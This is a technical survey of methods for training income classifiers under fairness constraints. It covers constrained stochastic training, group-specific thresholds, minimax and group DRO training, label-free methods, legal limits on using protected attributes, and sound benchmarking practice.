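In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of training a network under a fairness constraint. They used the ACSIncome data for Oklahoma, which cover 17,917 people, divided into white and non-white groups. The network had two hidden layers and did not receive race as a feature. The constraint limited the gap between the two groups' average losses, which are smooth, rather than the gap in any rate.

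All the algorithms work from small random samples of the data:

- The augmented Lagrangian method adds a penalty on the squared violation to the Lagrangian, and updates the network and the multipliers in turn.
- Its smoothed version also keeps the network's parameters close to a slowly moving average of their past values.
- The switching subgradient method checks the constraint at each step. It reduces the loss if the violation is within a tolerance, and reduces the violation otherwise.
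- Stochastic Ghost solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find a direction that lowers the loss and moves towards meeting the constraint.

The baselines were ordinary training and training with a penalty on the accuracy gap. Kliachkin and colleagues ran everything ten times and measured disparity by how far the groups' rates lay from their mean. These are the average results on test data:

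| Training | Overall accuracy | Disparity in selection rates | Disparity in true and false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.1% | 9.8 points | 15.5 points |
| With a penalty | 78.9% | 9.1 | 14.1 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 75.6% | 5.8 | 11.4 |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 77.7% | 8.3 | 10.8 |
| Switching subgradient | 78.8% | 10.3 | 16.8 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 76.1% | 8.6 | 12.3 |

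Kliachkin and colleagues judge the two augmented Lagrangian methods the best compromise. The smoothed method cut the disparity in error rates by nearly a third and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, which is no more than the usual variation between runs. The plain method lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. That is a large loss on these data, because always predicting "low" would be right for about 69% of white and 79% of non-white people.

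The switching subgradient method left both disparities slightly higher than ordinary training did. Kliachkin and colleagues write that it met the loss constraint best of all, which would make it a clear case of satisfying a substitute constraint without equalising the rates. But they also write that it favoured a low loss over the constraint, so the result is hard to interpret.

A second experiment, on data from Virginia, compared five groups by marital status. Ordinary training broke the limit for widowed, divorced and never-married people. Training with a penalty met every limit on the training data but eventually broke the one for divorced people on the test data. Its results also depended heavily on the penalty weight. The constrained methods were easier to tune, but none has been proven to converge for networks of this kind.

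The main results do not give accuracy by group, so they do not show whether the gaps shrank because predictions improved for one group or worsened for the other.

### Separate thresholds

A builder who already has a trained score can adjust the thresholds instead of training under a constraint. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) showed how to choose them. For equal opportunity, the program picks a target true positive rate, finds the threshold that produces it in each group, and adds up the errors. It then searches for the target with the fewest errors. The search is quick because the error has only one local minimum as the target varies.

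Equalized odds is harder because the false positive rates must match too. Each group has an ROC curve, which plots the score's true positive rate against its false positive rate. Each cut-off corresponds to one point on the curve, and equalized odds requires all groups to be at the same point. Two groups' curves might meet only at the ends, where the classifier selects nobody or everybody.

Randomising between two cut-offs makes more combinations of true and false positive rates possible. Suppose a high cut-off for men gives a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 5%, and a lower one gives 80% and 20%. Applying each to a random half of men gives 65% and 12.5%. Men who score above both cut-offs always get a "high" prediction, men below both always get a "low", and a coin toss decides for those in between.

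Randomising can move a group below its ROC curve but cannot raise it above the best mixtures of its own cut-offs. Exact equalized odds therefore limits every group to the performance the score can achieve for the group it predicts least well. Hardt and colleagues see this as a merit, because a company can then profit only by improving its predictions for that group. Until it does, the constraint levels down, making predictions worse for the other groups without making them better for that one.

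Allowing some slack softens this. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, who also tested threshold adjustment against many other methods, treat each group's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) as the unknowns. With *p* for a group's share of the population and *b* for its base rate, they

minimise the sum over groups of *p* × [*b* × (1 − TPR) + (1 − *b*) × FPR],

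subject to two conditions. No two groups may differ by more than the slack in either rate, and each group's pair of rates must be one that its own cut-offs, or mixtures of them, can produce. The objective and the conditions are all linear in the unknowns, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. In an example of theirs, exact equality required randomisation and a slack of 5 points did not.

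Menon and Williamson derived the best thresholds for demographic parity, which Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) write in terms of log-odds in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*. Above these thresholds, predicting "high" has a lower expected loss under the Lagrangian than predicting "low". With λ = 0.1 on Adult, the probability thresholds are 0.575 for men and 0.35 for women. Constrained training and threshold adjustment therefore lead to the same classifier if the model is flexible, has sex as an input and produces correct probabilities.

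Training under a fairness constraint and adjusting thresholds can give different results when the score is poor. Hardt and colleagues prove that the best classifier under any of these criteria needs only the group and the best possible score, and that a nearly perfect score gives a nearly optimal result. A restricted base model may produce a score that lacks information a fairer classifier would need, and then training under the constraint can do better.

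One argument for adjusting thresholds is convenience. If a regulator tightens the permitted disparity, the builder only has to search for a new λ, whereas a model trained under a constraint has to be retrained. Delaney and colleagues timed both methods on Adult under demographic parity. With two groups, adjusting thresholds took 0.6 seconds, including training the model, and the reductions approach took 20 seconds. The advantage shrinks quickly as groups are added, because their program tries combinations of thresholds. With five groups, the times were about 44 and 47 seconds.

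### A worked example

Take 200 men and 100 women whose scores are correct probabilities:

| Score | Men | High earners among them | Women | High earners among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 75 | 60 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.60 | 25 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 5 | 80 | 4 |
| All | 200 | 80 | 100 | 16 |

With a shared threshold of 0.5, the classifier correctly identifies 75 of the 80 high-earning men and 8 of the 16 high-earning women. Lowering the women's threshold to 0.4 identifies four more high-earning women but adds six false positives, a net loss of two correct predictions. Raising the men's threshold above 0.6 loses 15 true positives and avoids ten false positives, a net loss of five. Together, the two changes bring the true positive rate to 75% for both groups.

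| | Shared threshold | Women's cut-off lowered | Both cut-offs moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, men | 93.75% | 93.75% | 75% |
| True positive rate, women | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Equal opportunity difference | 43.75 points | 18.75 points | 0 points |
| Accuracy, men | 85% | 85% | 82.5% |
| Accuracy, women | 90% | 88% | 88% |
| Overall accuracy | 86.7% | 86% | 84.3% |

The last column shows the most accurate way to make the rates equal. Raising the women's rate above 75% would mean selecting women with a score of 0.05, and the false positives would add a net 18 errors for every high earner found. Lowering the men's rate further would mean rejecting men with a score of 0.80.

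Closing the gap lowered accuracy for men, who were already the worst-off group, from 85% to 82.5%. The constraint will probably have the same effect on Adult, where men have both the lower accuracy and the higher true positive rate. Moving a cut-off away from 0.5 can raise a group's accuracy only if its scores are wrong, for example if 60% of the women with a score of 0.40 were high earners.

### What happens to the other criteria

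In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) measured several disparities at once on ACSIncome with five groups. Two of them concern how reliable a prediction is. The precision gap compares groups by the share of people predicted "high" who are high earners, and the false omission gap compares them by the share of people predicted "low" who are high earners.

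Precision is difficult to constrain because it is averaged over the people the model labels positive, and that group changes with the model. The reductions approach of Agarwal and colleagues therefore cannot handle it. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2018) instead solves a series of simpler problems, each with fixed lower and upper limits on every group's precision. Jiang and Dobriban similarly fix a central value for the precision, which makes the constraint linear, and then search over possible values.

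They trained a neural network and adjusted its predictions with their own method and with an earlier one that handles fewer criteria. The figures are averages over 50 random splits, and the gaps are in percentage points:

| Constraint, with a slack of 5 points | Accuracy | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 25 | 24 | 9 | 23 | 8 |
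| Demographic parity | 78% | 6 | 7 | 9 | 35 | 15 |
| Equalized odds | 78% | 12 | 6 | 6 | 33 | 14 |
| Both, and equal precision | 69% | 5 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 23 |

Constraining only demographic parity lowered accuracy by one point and also removed most of the gap in true positive rates. But the gap in precision, the share of people predicted "high" who do earn more than $50,000, grew from 23 to 35 points. Adding a precision constraint fixed this but lowered accuracy to 69% and nearly tripled the original gap in false omission rates.

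Jiang and Dobriban also computed the best result possible from the same scores by choosing the adjustments on the test data itself. This too was 69%, so the ten-point loss is not due to a poor method of adjustment. When they required similar true positive rates, precision and false omission rates, with a slack of 10 points, accuracy fell from 78% to 57%, which is lower than the 63% achieved on the national data by always predicting "low". These trade-offs fit Elzayn and Goldin's accounting identity, under which reducing one kind of gap enlarges another unless the score improves.

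### Floors instead of equality

A builder who wants to protect the worst-off group can constrain its rate directly. Cotter and colleagues list several constraints that set a minimum for every group:

- **Minimum accuracy:** every group's accuracy is at least a stated level.
- **Minimum coverage:** every group's selection rate is at least a stated level.
- **Not worse off:** every group's accuracy is at least what it was under the classifier now in use.
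- **No lost benefits:** every group's selection rate is at least what it was under that classifier.

The same method can enforce a floor on each group's accuracy, but the multipliers affect the weights differently. The Lagrangian adds λ_g × (floor − accuracy_g) for each group *g*, with λ_g zero or more. This gives every member of the group a weight of 1 + λ_g/*p*_g, where *p*_g is the group's share of the data. Weights rise for groups below the floor and never drop below 1, so a mistake always increases the training objective. Under a constraint on the gap between groups, a mistake about a member of the better-served group can lower the objective.

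In the worked example, the middle column shows the results of requiring a true positive rate of at least 75% for both women and men. The women's cut-off falls to 0.4, and the men's stays the same because their rate is already above 75%. Women gain as much as they would under exact equality, but men keep their 85% accuracy, and overall accuracy is 86% instead of 84.3%.

A floor can also be impossible to meet. No pair of thresholds in the example gives men an accuracy above 85%, so meeting a floor of 86% would require better features or a better model. The minimax value is the highest accuracy floor that any available model can meet. A "not worse off" constraint would rule out every change in the example, because each group already has its most accurate threshold.

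Cotter and colleagues favour floors where some groups are much easier to classify than others, because only a useless classifier may then achieve equality. As with gaps, a model that meets a floor on its training data may miss it on new cases, so it is safer to check on held-out data.

### Whether the law allows the group to be used

Threshold adjustment requires each person's group membership at the time of the decision, while constrained training requires it only during training, provided the builder leaves it out of the features. The difference matters legally because, as Celis and colleagues point out, a classifier that uses group membership can treat two otherwise identical people differently.

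In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment-related tests, or to adjust the scores, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This describes threshold adjustment almost exactly. For lending, Regulation B under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars creditors from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, unless another law permits or requires it. A lender could hardly set separate thresholds for women and men under this rule, and inferring an applicant's sex from other features would probably not make them lawful. It is less clear whether a lender may use sex only during training.

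European Union law leads to a similar result through different rules. Directive 2000/43/EC prohibits treating someone less favourably because of racial or ethnic origin in the supply of goods and services, including loans, and Directive 2004/113/EC prohibits the same because of sex. A man rejected under a higher cut-off for men would have an obvious complaint. Both directives let member states adopt measures to compensate for disadvantages, but a lender cannot adopt such measures on its own authority.

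Even holding the data can be a problem in the EU, because the General Data Protection Regulation restricts the processing of data on racial or ethnic origin, though not on sex. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows providers of high-risk systems, including credit scoring, to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Safeguards apply, including deleting the data afterwards. This exception helps a builder who wants to measure disparities or train under a fairness constraint, but it does not authorise separate thresholds by race.

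## Minimising the error of the worst-off group

For a given base model, minimax training looks for the model *f* that minimises the largest of the group errors error₁(*f*), …, error_K(*f*), where K is the number of groups. Ordinary training (ERM) usually achieves the same result when the base model is flexible and the features reveal the groups, so minimax methods matter most for simple models and for groups that the label helps to define. Like constrained training, minimax methods need each person's group only during training.

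### The MinimaxFair algorithm

Diana and colleagues turn the problem into a game between a learner, which chooses models, and a regulator, which sets a weight for each group. Their algorithm, MinimaxFair, has these steps:

1. Each group's weight starts at its share of the data.
2. The learner trains the model with the lowest weighted sum of group errors. In the first round this is the ERM model.
3. The regulator multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × error), where "error" is the group's error under the new model and η is a step size.
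4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 for T rounds.
5. The result is a mixture, which picks one of the T models at random for each prediction.

Suppose a large group has a weight of 0.8 and an error of 0.10, a small group has a weight of 0.2 and an error of 0.20, and the step size is 1. The update gives 0.8 × e^0.10 = 0.884 and 0.2 × e^0.20 = 0.244. Dividing each by their sum gives new weights of about 0.78 and 0.22.

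Each such round raises the small group's weight relative to the large group's by about 10.5%. If the errors never changed, the weights would be equal after 14 rounds, and the small group's weight would then become the larger one. In practice, the small group's error tends to fall as its weight grows, while the large group's error rises, and the weights stop shifting once the two errors are equal. A group whose error stays higher however the model is trained ends up with a weight close to 1, as probably happens with men on Adult.

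The mixture's worst-group error is close to the minimax value V, the lowest worst-group error possible. In any round, a minimax model would have a weighted average error of at most V, since none of its group errors exceeds V. The learner's model has the lowest weighted average error, so its average is also at most V. The exponential update guarantees that the regulator does almost as well over all the rounds as if it had put all the weight on the group with the highest average error. Each group's error under the mixture equals its average error over the rounds, so the mixture's worst-group error is at most V plus a small amount.

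### How many rounds, and how good a learner

The small amount is √(ln K / 2T) if the step size is √(8 ln K / T). (The published proof leaves out the second square root.) To get within ε of the minimax value, the algorithm thus needs

T = ln K / (2ε²)

rounds. For two groups and a margin of one percentage point, that is about 3,470 rounds. For 20 groups it is about 15,000, so adding groups is cheap, but halving the margin quadruples the number of rounds. The matching step size is 4ε, or 0.04 for a one-point margin, far smaller than the 1 in the example.

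The bound assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum in every round. This is possible for linear regression with squared loss, but no efficient method is known for exactly minimising zero-one loss in classification. Diana and colleagues therefore use logistic regression and update the weights from its smooth log loss, so the guarantee, where it holds, applies to log loss and not to the share of people misclassified. The two measures can rank groups differently, because one confident mistake can add more to the log loss than five marginal ones. A score of 0.01 for an actual high earner adds 4.6, while a score of 0.45 adds 0.8.

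They call the algorithm a principled heuristic in these cases and test it experimentally. On data from 45,211 customers of a Portuguese bank, the curve relating overall to worst-group performance had a similar shape for log loss and classification error. This is reassuring for one dataset, but a builder who cares about accuracy should still measure it directly.

As with the reductions approach, the method fails if the learner memorises the training data. Every group's training error is then zero from the first round, so the weights stay the same as in ERM.

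Even an exact solution is optimal only for the training data. The difference between training and true error shrinks roughly with the square root of a group's size, so the size of the smallest group limits how tight the guarantee on the highest group error can be. When Diana and colleagues classified 50,790 network connections as attacks or normal traffic, the highest group error was 0.22% on the training data and 0.29% on held-out data. The increase was small, but a different group had the highest error on the held-out data. In data on bicycle rentals in Seoul, with a few thousand cases per group, training and held-out errors were nearly identical.

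### Trading worst-group error against overall error

A relaxed version of the algorithm finds the model with the lowest overall error among those that keep every group's error at or below a chosen limit γ. Each group's weight is its share of the data plus an extra weight that starts at zero. After every round, the regulator adds η × (error − γ) to the extra weight but never lets it fall below zero. With the same two groups as before, a limit of 0.15 and a step size η of 1, the large group's extra weight stays at zero and the small group's becomes 0.05, so the learner's next weights are 0.80 and 0.25. Once the small group's error drops below the limit, its extra weight shrinks.

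The proof of convergence does not help in planning a run. It requires (1/ε² + 2K)² / (4ε²) rounds, which is about 250 billion for two groups and a one-point margin.

To trace the trade-off, the builder first runs MinimaxFair. Its result gives the lowest limit on group error that any model can meet, and its first round, which is ERM, gives the highest limit worth considering. The builder then runs the relaxed version for several limits in between and plots overall error against the highest group error.

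Because the results are mixtures, every point on a straight line between two of them is also achievable. Suppose one model has errors of 10% in a group with 80% of the people and 20% in the rest, for an overall error of 12%, and another has errors of 13% and 17%, for an overall error of 13.8%. Choosing between the models by coin toss gives a highest group error of 18.5% and an overall error of 12.9%, so each one-point reduction in the worst group's error raises the overall error by 0.6 points. On the bank data and on crime data for American communities, the curves were convex when measured in the loss used for training. The first improvements for the worst-off group therefore raised the overall loss the least, and a builder can stop where further improvements begin to raise it sharply.

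### Why equal errors are never better

For every group, a minimax model *f* is at least as accurate as any equal-error model from the same class. The common error *e* of such a model cannot be lower than the minimax value V, so

error_k(*f*) ≤ V ≤ *e* for every group *k*.

The inequality can be an equality. With two groups, a minimax model often has equal errors and so meets both goals. With more groups, minimax training typically equalises the highest errors and leaves the others lower. In the crime data, where Diana and colleagues grouped communities by their largest racial group, three groups had almost the same error and mostly white communities had a slightly lower one. The result applies only to equal errors, not to equal true positive rates. An approximate minimax model can also miss V by the margin ε.

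The bicycle data show the difference most clearly. Diana and colleagues grouped the hours by season and trained one linear regression for minimax error and another for equal errors. The equal-error model raised the errors for winter and autumn to the minimax value and left the errors for the other seasons unchanged.

Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) conclude in *Minimax Pareto Fairness* that builders required to equalise error across groups can first train a minimax model, then add errors for the better-served groups until every group's error equals that of the worst-off group, V. The result is at least as good as any equal-error model from the original class. For a group with an error of 29.5%, reversing a random 7.3% of the predictions would raise the error to 32.5%. Few builders would want to defend adding errors deliberately, but equal-error training can have the same effect or a worse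 one.

On the COMPAS reoffending data, equal-error training did about six points worse than minimax training, and part of the reason may be technical. A program that equalises errors sometimes has to reward mistakes about the better-served group, which means giving its members negative weights. Logistic regression with negative weights no longer has a convex loss, so its training can fail. Diana and colleagues therefore used a cruder base model for both methods, which uses linear regression to predict the loss from each possible label and chooses the label with the lower predicted loss. Minimax training needs only non-negative weights and could have used logistic regression. The comparison also uses data on 4,904 people and measures only training error, so it shows that equal-error training can do much worse but doesn't estimate how much worse it usually does on new cases.

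### Choosing between tied models

Several models can share the lowest possible worst-group error and still have very different error rates on the other groups. Suppose 80% of people are in group A, 10% are in B and 10% are in C, and no model can get C's error below 20%.

| Model | Error, A | Error, B | Error, C | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 13% | 14% | 20% | 13.8% |
| Q | 12% | 18% | 20% | 13.4% |
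| R | 14% | 18% | 20% | 15.0% |

All three are minimax models. Martinez and colleagues add the condition that the model must lie on the Pareto frontier, which excludes R, because P is better for A and B and no worse for C. The relaxed version of MinimaxFair, with its limit set at 20%, selects Q for its low overall error. This choice always lies on the frontier, since a model that was better for one group and no worse for the rest would have a lower overall error. However, the choice favours the largest group.

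In *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) define lexicographic fairness as minimising the highest group error, then minimising the second-highest among the models that achieve that minimum, and so on. They ask why a model builder who cares about the worst-off group should stop caring about the next one once the first group's error has been minimised.

The difficulty is that small mistakes at one step can upset the later ones. Take two models and three groups:

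| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Second model | 52% | 0% | 50% |
| Equal mixture | 51% | 25% | 25% |

Under the lexicographic rule, the builder chooses the first model, whose errors in descending order are 50%, 50% and 0%. If sampling error leads the builder to believe that the lowest achievable maximum error is 51%, the mixture also becomes eligible. The builder then chooses the mixture because it cuts the second-highest error from 50% to 25%, even though it raises the lowest error from 0% to 25%. Diana and colleagues propose a definition of approximate lexicographic fairness that allows for this instability, along with algorithms for achieving it. To keep the problem convex, they limit the sum of the errors in every set of two groups, every set of three, and so on, instead of limiting the second- or third-highest error directly.

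When the groups are the two sexes, lexicographic fairness and breaking ties by overall error will usually pick the same model. They can pick different models when the groups are the five race categories in Adult, but the smallest categories have so few members that the order of their errors is uncertain.

Martinez and colleagues also compare minimax with minimising the gap in error between groups. With two groups, the model on the frontier with the smallest gap is also the minimax model, but with three groups it may not be. For example, errors of 14%, 14% and 21% have a smaller gap than errors of 10%, 18% and 20%, but a higher maximum.

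### Group DRO

MinimaxFair trains a complete model in every round, which is practical for logistic regression but not for a large neural network. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) combines the two players' moves in one training run. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) describes a standard version. The program takes a small random batch of examples, improves the network slightly on the weighted loss, and every few steps multiplies each group's weight by the exponential of its loss. The goal is the same as MinimaxFair's, with loss in place of error. Group DRO is faster and produces a single final model, so two people with identical features get the same prediction.

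Small groups make training noisy. A batch of 512 contains about five members of a group that makes up 1% of the data. If that group's weight has risen to one half, each of the five counts 50 times as much as in ordinary training, so the network's updates may change direction from one batch to the next. To reduce this noise, the program can instead draw half of every batch from the group and leave the loss unweighted.

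Cairney-Leeming and colleagues compared the two approaches in private training, which limits how much any one example can influence the model and adds noise. Sampling by group weight raised worst-group accuracy from 62.8% to 75.2% on images of digits and from 28.3% to 64.4% on photographs of faces. On a table of bank-account applications, the closest of the three to income data, it rose only from 44.9% to 46.3%, which is within the variation between runs. The limit on each example's influence cancels part of a large weight, so sampling probably has less of an advantage in ordinary training.

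In its usual form group DRO trains neural networks, which means that on income data it has to compete with boosted trees.

### Training without group labels

Developers who do not record sex or race can still protect every group above a certain size by protecting every possible subset of that size. If each group makes up at least a share α of *n* training examples, no group's average loss can exceed the average of the α*n* largest losses in the whole dataset. This is because a group's average is at most the average of its own α*n* largest losses, which cannot be larger than the α*n* largest overall. *Alpha and Prejudice* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) minimises this bound during training.

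The builder needs to know α, which a survey can estimate without exposing anyone's true answer. Each person tosses a coin in private and reports their sex truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they toss again and answer "female" for heads and "male" for tails. If a share β of people answer "female", the share of women is about 2β − ½. For example, if 42% answer "female", about 34% are women.

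The protection is weak, however, because the worst subset may be unrelated to sex or race. A logistic regression on Adult misclassifies about 14% of people. Women are one third of the population and have an error of 7%, but the bound for a group of that size is 42%, which is the error it would have if it contained all the mistakes. For a group of 10%, such as Black people, the bound is 100%, because the worst subset of that size consists entirely of mistakes. Training on this goal gives more weight to the people who are hardest to predict, including those with wrong labels.

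Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, try to avoid this by restricting which subsets count. A second model, the adversary, takes each person's features and label as input and sets that person's weight to maximise the learner's weighted loss. In their experiments the adversary is linear, so it can raise the weights of a recognisable kind of person but cannot single out scattered individuals. Every weight stays above 1 and the average is 2, so nobody drops out of the training.

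On the Adult dataset, they compared this method with distributionally robust optimisation over subsets (DRO, as distinct from group DRO) and with fixed weights. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen high earner gets a higher score than a randomly chosen low earner. The groups are White and Black people, men and women, and the four combinations of race and sex.

| Training | Uses race and sex | Overall AUC | Lowest group AUC | AUC, Black women |
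|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 0.898 | 0.867 | 0.875 |
| DRO, with its original tuning | no | 0.874 | 0.843 | 0.891 |
| DRO, tuned for overall AUC | no | 0.899 | 0.869 | 0.933 |
| Fixed weights by group | yes | 0.897 | 0.876 | 0.883 |
| Fixed weights by group and label | yes | 0.897 | 0.877 | 0.932 |
| Adversarial reweighting | no | 0.907 | 0.881 | 0.942 |

Adversarial reweighting ranks first in every column, but tuning matters more than the choice between the two methods that do not use group labels. The two DRO rows differ only in how Lahoti and colleagues chose one setting, yet their lowest group AUCs differ by 0.026. DRO looks harmful with the first choice but matches ordinary training with the second. The better-tuned DRO is only 0.012 behind adversarial reweighting.

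The gain for the worst-off group is also less general than it looks. White men, who have the lowest average AUC under adversarial reweighting, improved only from 0.879 under ordinary training to 0.881. Black women gained far more. Their AUC varied a lot across the ten runs of ordinary training, so they were presumably the lowest group in some of those runs, which would explain why the lowest group AUC in each run averaged only 0.867.

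It is doubtful that the adversary discovers hidden demographic groups. When Lahoti and colleagues gave it only race and sex, Black women's AUC was 0.879, hardly better than with ordinary training, but when they added the label it was 0.907. The learned weights were high for all high earners, even those the model already classified correctly, so much of the benefit may come from giving the rarer label more weight. Lahoti and colleagues also report that a linear model can infer race from the other features and the label with 90% accuracy, but always guessing "White" would be right about as often. The accuracy for sex was 84%, compared with about 67% for always guessing "male", which is evidence that the features do reveal sex.

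AUC does not depend on a threshold, so the table does not show how many people in each group a finished classifier would misclassify. Wrong labels remain a problem for both methods. In one test on Adult, Lahoti and colleagues set α to 0.2 and reversed a growing share of the training labels. The two methods did about equally well until that share passed a fifth, and then DRO's performance dropped sharply. On COMPAS, whose labels are known to be noisy, neither method raised the lowest group AUC above that of ordinary training.

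A developer who has no group labels cannot check the worst-off group's error either. Even a small sample of people who volunteer their sex and race would allow a rough test.

### Groups that combine sex and income

Delaney and colleagues compared ERM with minimax training on Adult, using groups defined by combinations of sex and income. They also tested separate thresholds on boosted trees.

| | Worst-cell accuracy, training data | Worst-cell accuracy, test data | Overall accuracy, test data |
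|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.3% | 59.6% | 86.6% |
| Minimax training | 85.2% | 77.9% | 84.1% |
| Separate thresholds for each sex | not given | 80.5% | 84.6% |

Separate thresholds did better than minimax training on both test measures, with far less effort. The OxonFair toolkit kept the trained trees unchanged and searched for the pair of thresholds with the highest worst-cell accuracy on held-out data. Minimax training scored seven points lower on test data than on training data, so overfitting probably explains part of why it did worse. The remaining advantage of minimax training is that the finished model may not need a person's sex as an input.

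The published formula for the measure does not match its description. In the text, Delaney and colleagues describe accuracy among people with a positive label and among people with a negative label, which would be

TP / (TP + FN) and TN / (TN + FP),

where TP, FN, TN and FP are the counts of true positives, false negatives, true negatives and false positives. The formula they print divides by TP + FP and by TN + FN instead, and so measures how often a "high" or a "low" prediction is right. For the logistic regression whose confusion matrices Zhang and colleagues published, the lowest value for either sex is 55.1% by the description and 73.0% by the formula. The 59.6% for ERM is much closer to the first, so the formula is probably a misprint and the table probably shows what the text describes.

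The gain in worst-cell accuracy may even have come with lower accuracy for the worse-off sex. The scores separate high from low earners less well among men than among women, so men are likely to determine the minimum. Worst-cell accuracy for men is highest at the threshold where the model is right equally often about high-earning and low-earning men. If both accuracies are near 80.5%, men's overall accuracy is too, which is below the 82.6% that logistic regression achieved for men. The table has no figures by sex, so this estimate rests on an assumption.

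### Searching the frontier with another metric

Some builders want a model on the Pareto frontier but judge it by a gap, such as the difference in true positive rates. Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, propose a method for this called BADR. It solves two problems, one inside the other:

- The inner problem trains a model on a weighted sum of the groups' average losses, with weights that add up to 1.
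- The outer problem adjusts those weights until the trained model has the best value of the chosen fairness metric.

With only two groups, women and men, the outer problem is a search over a single number, men's share of the weight. Under mild conditions, every value gives a model on the frontier of group losses, so the method cannot reduce a gap by needlessly raising one sex's loss. If the chosen metric is the highest group loss, BADR becomes a minimax method.

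Penalising disparity does not guarantee that a model stays on the frontier. Tanji and colleagues trained logistic regressions to predict employment from American Community Survey data and gradually increased a fairness penalty. The models moved clearly away from the frontier in all three samples. Weighting examples by both label and group, as Kamiran and Calders do, can also move a model away from the frontier.

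Tanji and colleagues compared BADR with minimax training, two fixed weightings and training on one group alone, on eleven datasets including Adult and ACSIncome. They report that BADR improved the chosen fairness metric over all the alternatives and did not reduce accuracy on test data. The design nearly guarantees the fairness result, because BADR searches a set of models that contains the alternatives and picks the one with the best value of the metric. On the training data, it can do worse than them only if the search fails. By the same reasoning, it cannot achieve a lower worst-group training loss than an exact minimax model of the same kind. The comparison therefore supports using BADR to reduce a gap between groups, but gives no reason to prefer it for improving worst-group accuracy.

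They also state that every minimax model lies on the frontier if the group losses are convex, but convexity alone is not enough. Suppose a model has one coefficient *w*, the first group's loss is always 1, and the second group's loss is *w*². Both losses are convex, and every *w* between −1 and 1 is minimax because the higher of the two losses is 1, but only *w* = 0 is on the frontier. The statement holds if all the losses are strictly convex, as they are for logistic regression with an L2 penalty on the coefficients. BADR's guarantees require strongly convex losses and a smooth version of the fairness metric, so they do not extend to boosted trees.

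## Comparing methods on equal terms

The design of a comparison can determine which method scores best. Han, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *FFB*, collected the accuracies that earlier fairness papers had reported on Adult and found that they ranged from about 68% to about 85%. The lowest figure is well below the 76% achieved by always predicting "low". They attribute the spread to inconsistent ways of preparing and splitting the data. Fairness methods often change accuracy by only a percentage point or two, so differences this large can hide a method's effect or make it seem to have one when it doesn't.

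A fair comparison has six steps:

1. Give every method the same people, features and split into training, validation and test data.
2. Use the same base model wherever the methods allow it.
3. Spend the same effort on tuning each method, including ordinary training.
4. Run each method at many strengths and compare whole frontiers instead of single points.
5. Choose models on the validation data, by the metric that matters for the task.
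6. Evaluate the chosen models once on the test data.

If methods get different data, chance differences between samples look like differences between methods. Han, Chi and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network ten times on Adult, with a new random split each time. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, while the gap in true positive rates between the sexes averaged 7.9 points with a standard deviation of 2.9. A researcher who ran the ordinary network on one split and a fairness method on another could easily get gaps of 10.8 and 5.0 points by chance, and credit the method with halving the gap. Methods also need the same features. If only one method may use a person's sex when it makes a prediction, the comparison partly measures how much that information helps.

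If fairness methods are compared using different base models, one can look better only because its base model is stronger. Boosted trees are 2.6 points more accurate than logistic regression on ACSIncome. A fairness method that lowered the accuracy of boosted trees by two points would still leave them more accurate than plain logistic regression, so comparing the two would hide the loss.

Unequal tuning has a similar effect and usually favours the new method. Gardner and colleagues note that earlier papers often compared a new method with a baseline at fixed settings, or left the base model untuned. Equal tuning effort can mean either trying the same number of configurations or using the same computing time. In Cruz and Hardt's experiments, for example, the reductions approach took about ten times as long to fit as the boosted trees it was based on.

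A single point per method is often not enough to rank methods. For example, a model with 86% accuracy and a 17-point gap is neither better nor worse than one with 84% and a 5-point gap. Cruz and Hardt point out that researchers typically ran threshold adjustment at exact equality while other methods kept some disparity, which made threshold adjustment look less accurate than it was. A frontier also makes it possible to check whether a method does better than changing predictions at random. *ABCFair* describes an earlier benchmark, Fairea, that overwrites predictions at random to set a baseline that any useful method has to beat. Replacing a random half of the predictions from Zhang and colleagues' logistic regression with "low" would reduce the gap in selection rates from 17.2 to 8.6 points and accuracy from 86.0% to 81.2%.

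Choosing models by their test results favors those that scored well by chance. Suppose fifty models are equally good, but their measured accuracies vary independently by chance with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The model with the highest measured accuracy will look about 0.7 points better than it is. The problem is worse for disparities than for accuracy, because disparities fluctuate more during training on income data. A researcher who stopped training when the results looked best would therefore report a result that was partly due to chance. Han, Chi and colleagues, who found these larger fluctuations, instead stopped every run by the same rule, once the size of the training steps had fallen below a set level.

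For the same reason, researchers must run the final test only once. If they see the results, change the method and test again, the test data have become validation data, and some of the improvement will not carry over to new people.

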